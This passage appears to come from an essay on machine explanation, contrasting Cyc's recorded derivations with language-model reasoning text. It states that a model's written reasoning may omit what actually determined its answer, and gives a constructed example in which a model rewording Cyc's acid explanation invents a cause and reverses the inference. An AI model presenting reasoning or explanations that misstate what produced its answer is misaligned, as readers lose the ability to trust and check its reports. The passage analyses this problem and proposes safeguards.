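Cyc's derivation is a record of the computation, so an accurate report of it shows the reader what produced the answer. A language model's written reasoning is text that the model generates. This text can influence the answer, especially if the model writes it before the answer, but it may omit whatever determined the answer or include steps that made no difference. In both cases, a reader can check whether each written step is correct, but she can't assume that the language model's steps explain why it gave its answer.

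One way to combine the two is to let Cyc find the derivation and use a language model only to improve the English. This could remove repeated phrases, replace variables with "it" and add words such as "therefore". The danger is that the model will also improve the content. Take the filtered explanation for hydrogen chloride in toluene, which says that hydrogen chloride is a strong acid, that strong acids are strong electrolytes and that strong electrolytes dissociate completely. A model might turn it into this (a constructed example):

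> Hydrogen chloride is a strong acid. When it dissolves, its molecules react with the solvent and split completely into ions, so it is a strong electrolyte.

The new sentence reads much better, but the cause it gives, a reaction with the solvent, was not in Cyc's derivation. It suggests that Cyc had considered the solvent, when the mistake was that Cyc's rule ignored the solvent. The word "so" also reverses the argument, since Cyc inferred "dissociates completely" from "strong electrolyte". A student who wanted to learn about acids in water might prefer this version, but it would be less useful than the stiff original to a chemist looking for the faulty rule.

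A different rewording, such as "reacts with water", would be no more faithful, but it could help the chemist by accident because she knows that the sample contains toluene. Even dropping one word can matter. If a model shortened "termites typically eat wood" to "termites eat wood", the reader would lose the only sign that the rule has exceptions.

These examples show that improving the prose can make an explanation less faithful to the derivation, but they don't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require separate scores for how easily people read the new text, how many of its claims have no counterpart in the derivation, and how many supports it drops or changes. Asking readers which version they prefer would measure only the first of these, and they would probably prefer the version with the invented cause.

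Moore and Paris required an explanation to come directly from the knowledge that the system used to solve the problem, so that the wording wouldn't go out of date when the program changed. A language model that rewrites each new derivation avoids that problem, but brings in knowledge from outside the derivation. That knowledge could still be useful if the display kept it separate. Sentences that express supports could link to them, and the display could label anything without a link as background. The student would still learn that hydrogen chloride reacts with water, and the chemist could see that Cyc hadn't used that fact. A person or another program would have to check the links, because a model that adds a plausible reason could just as easily link it to the wrong support.
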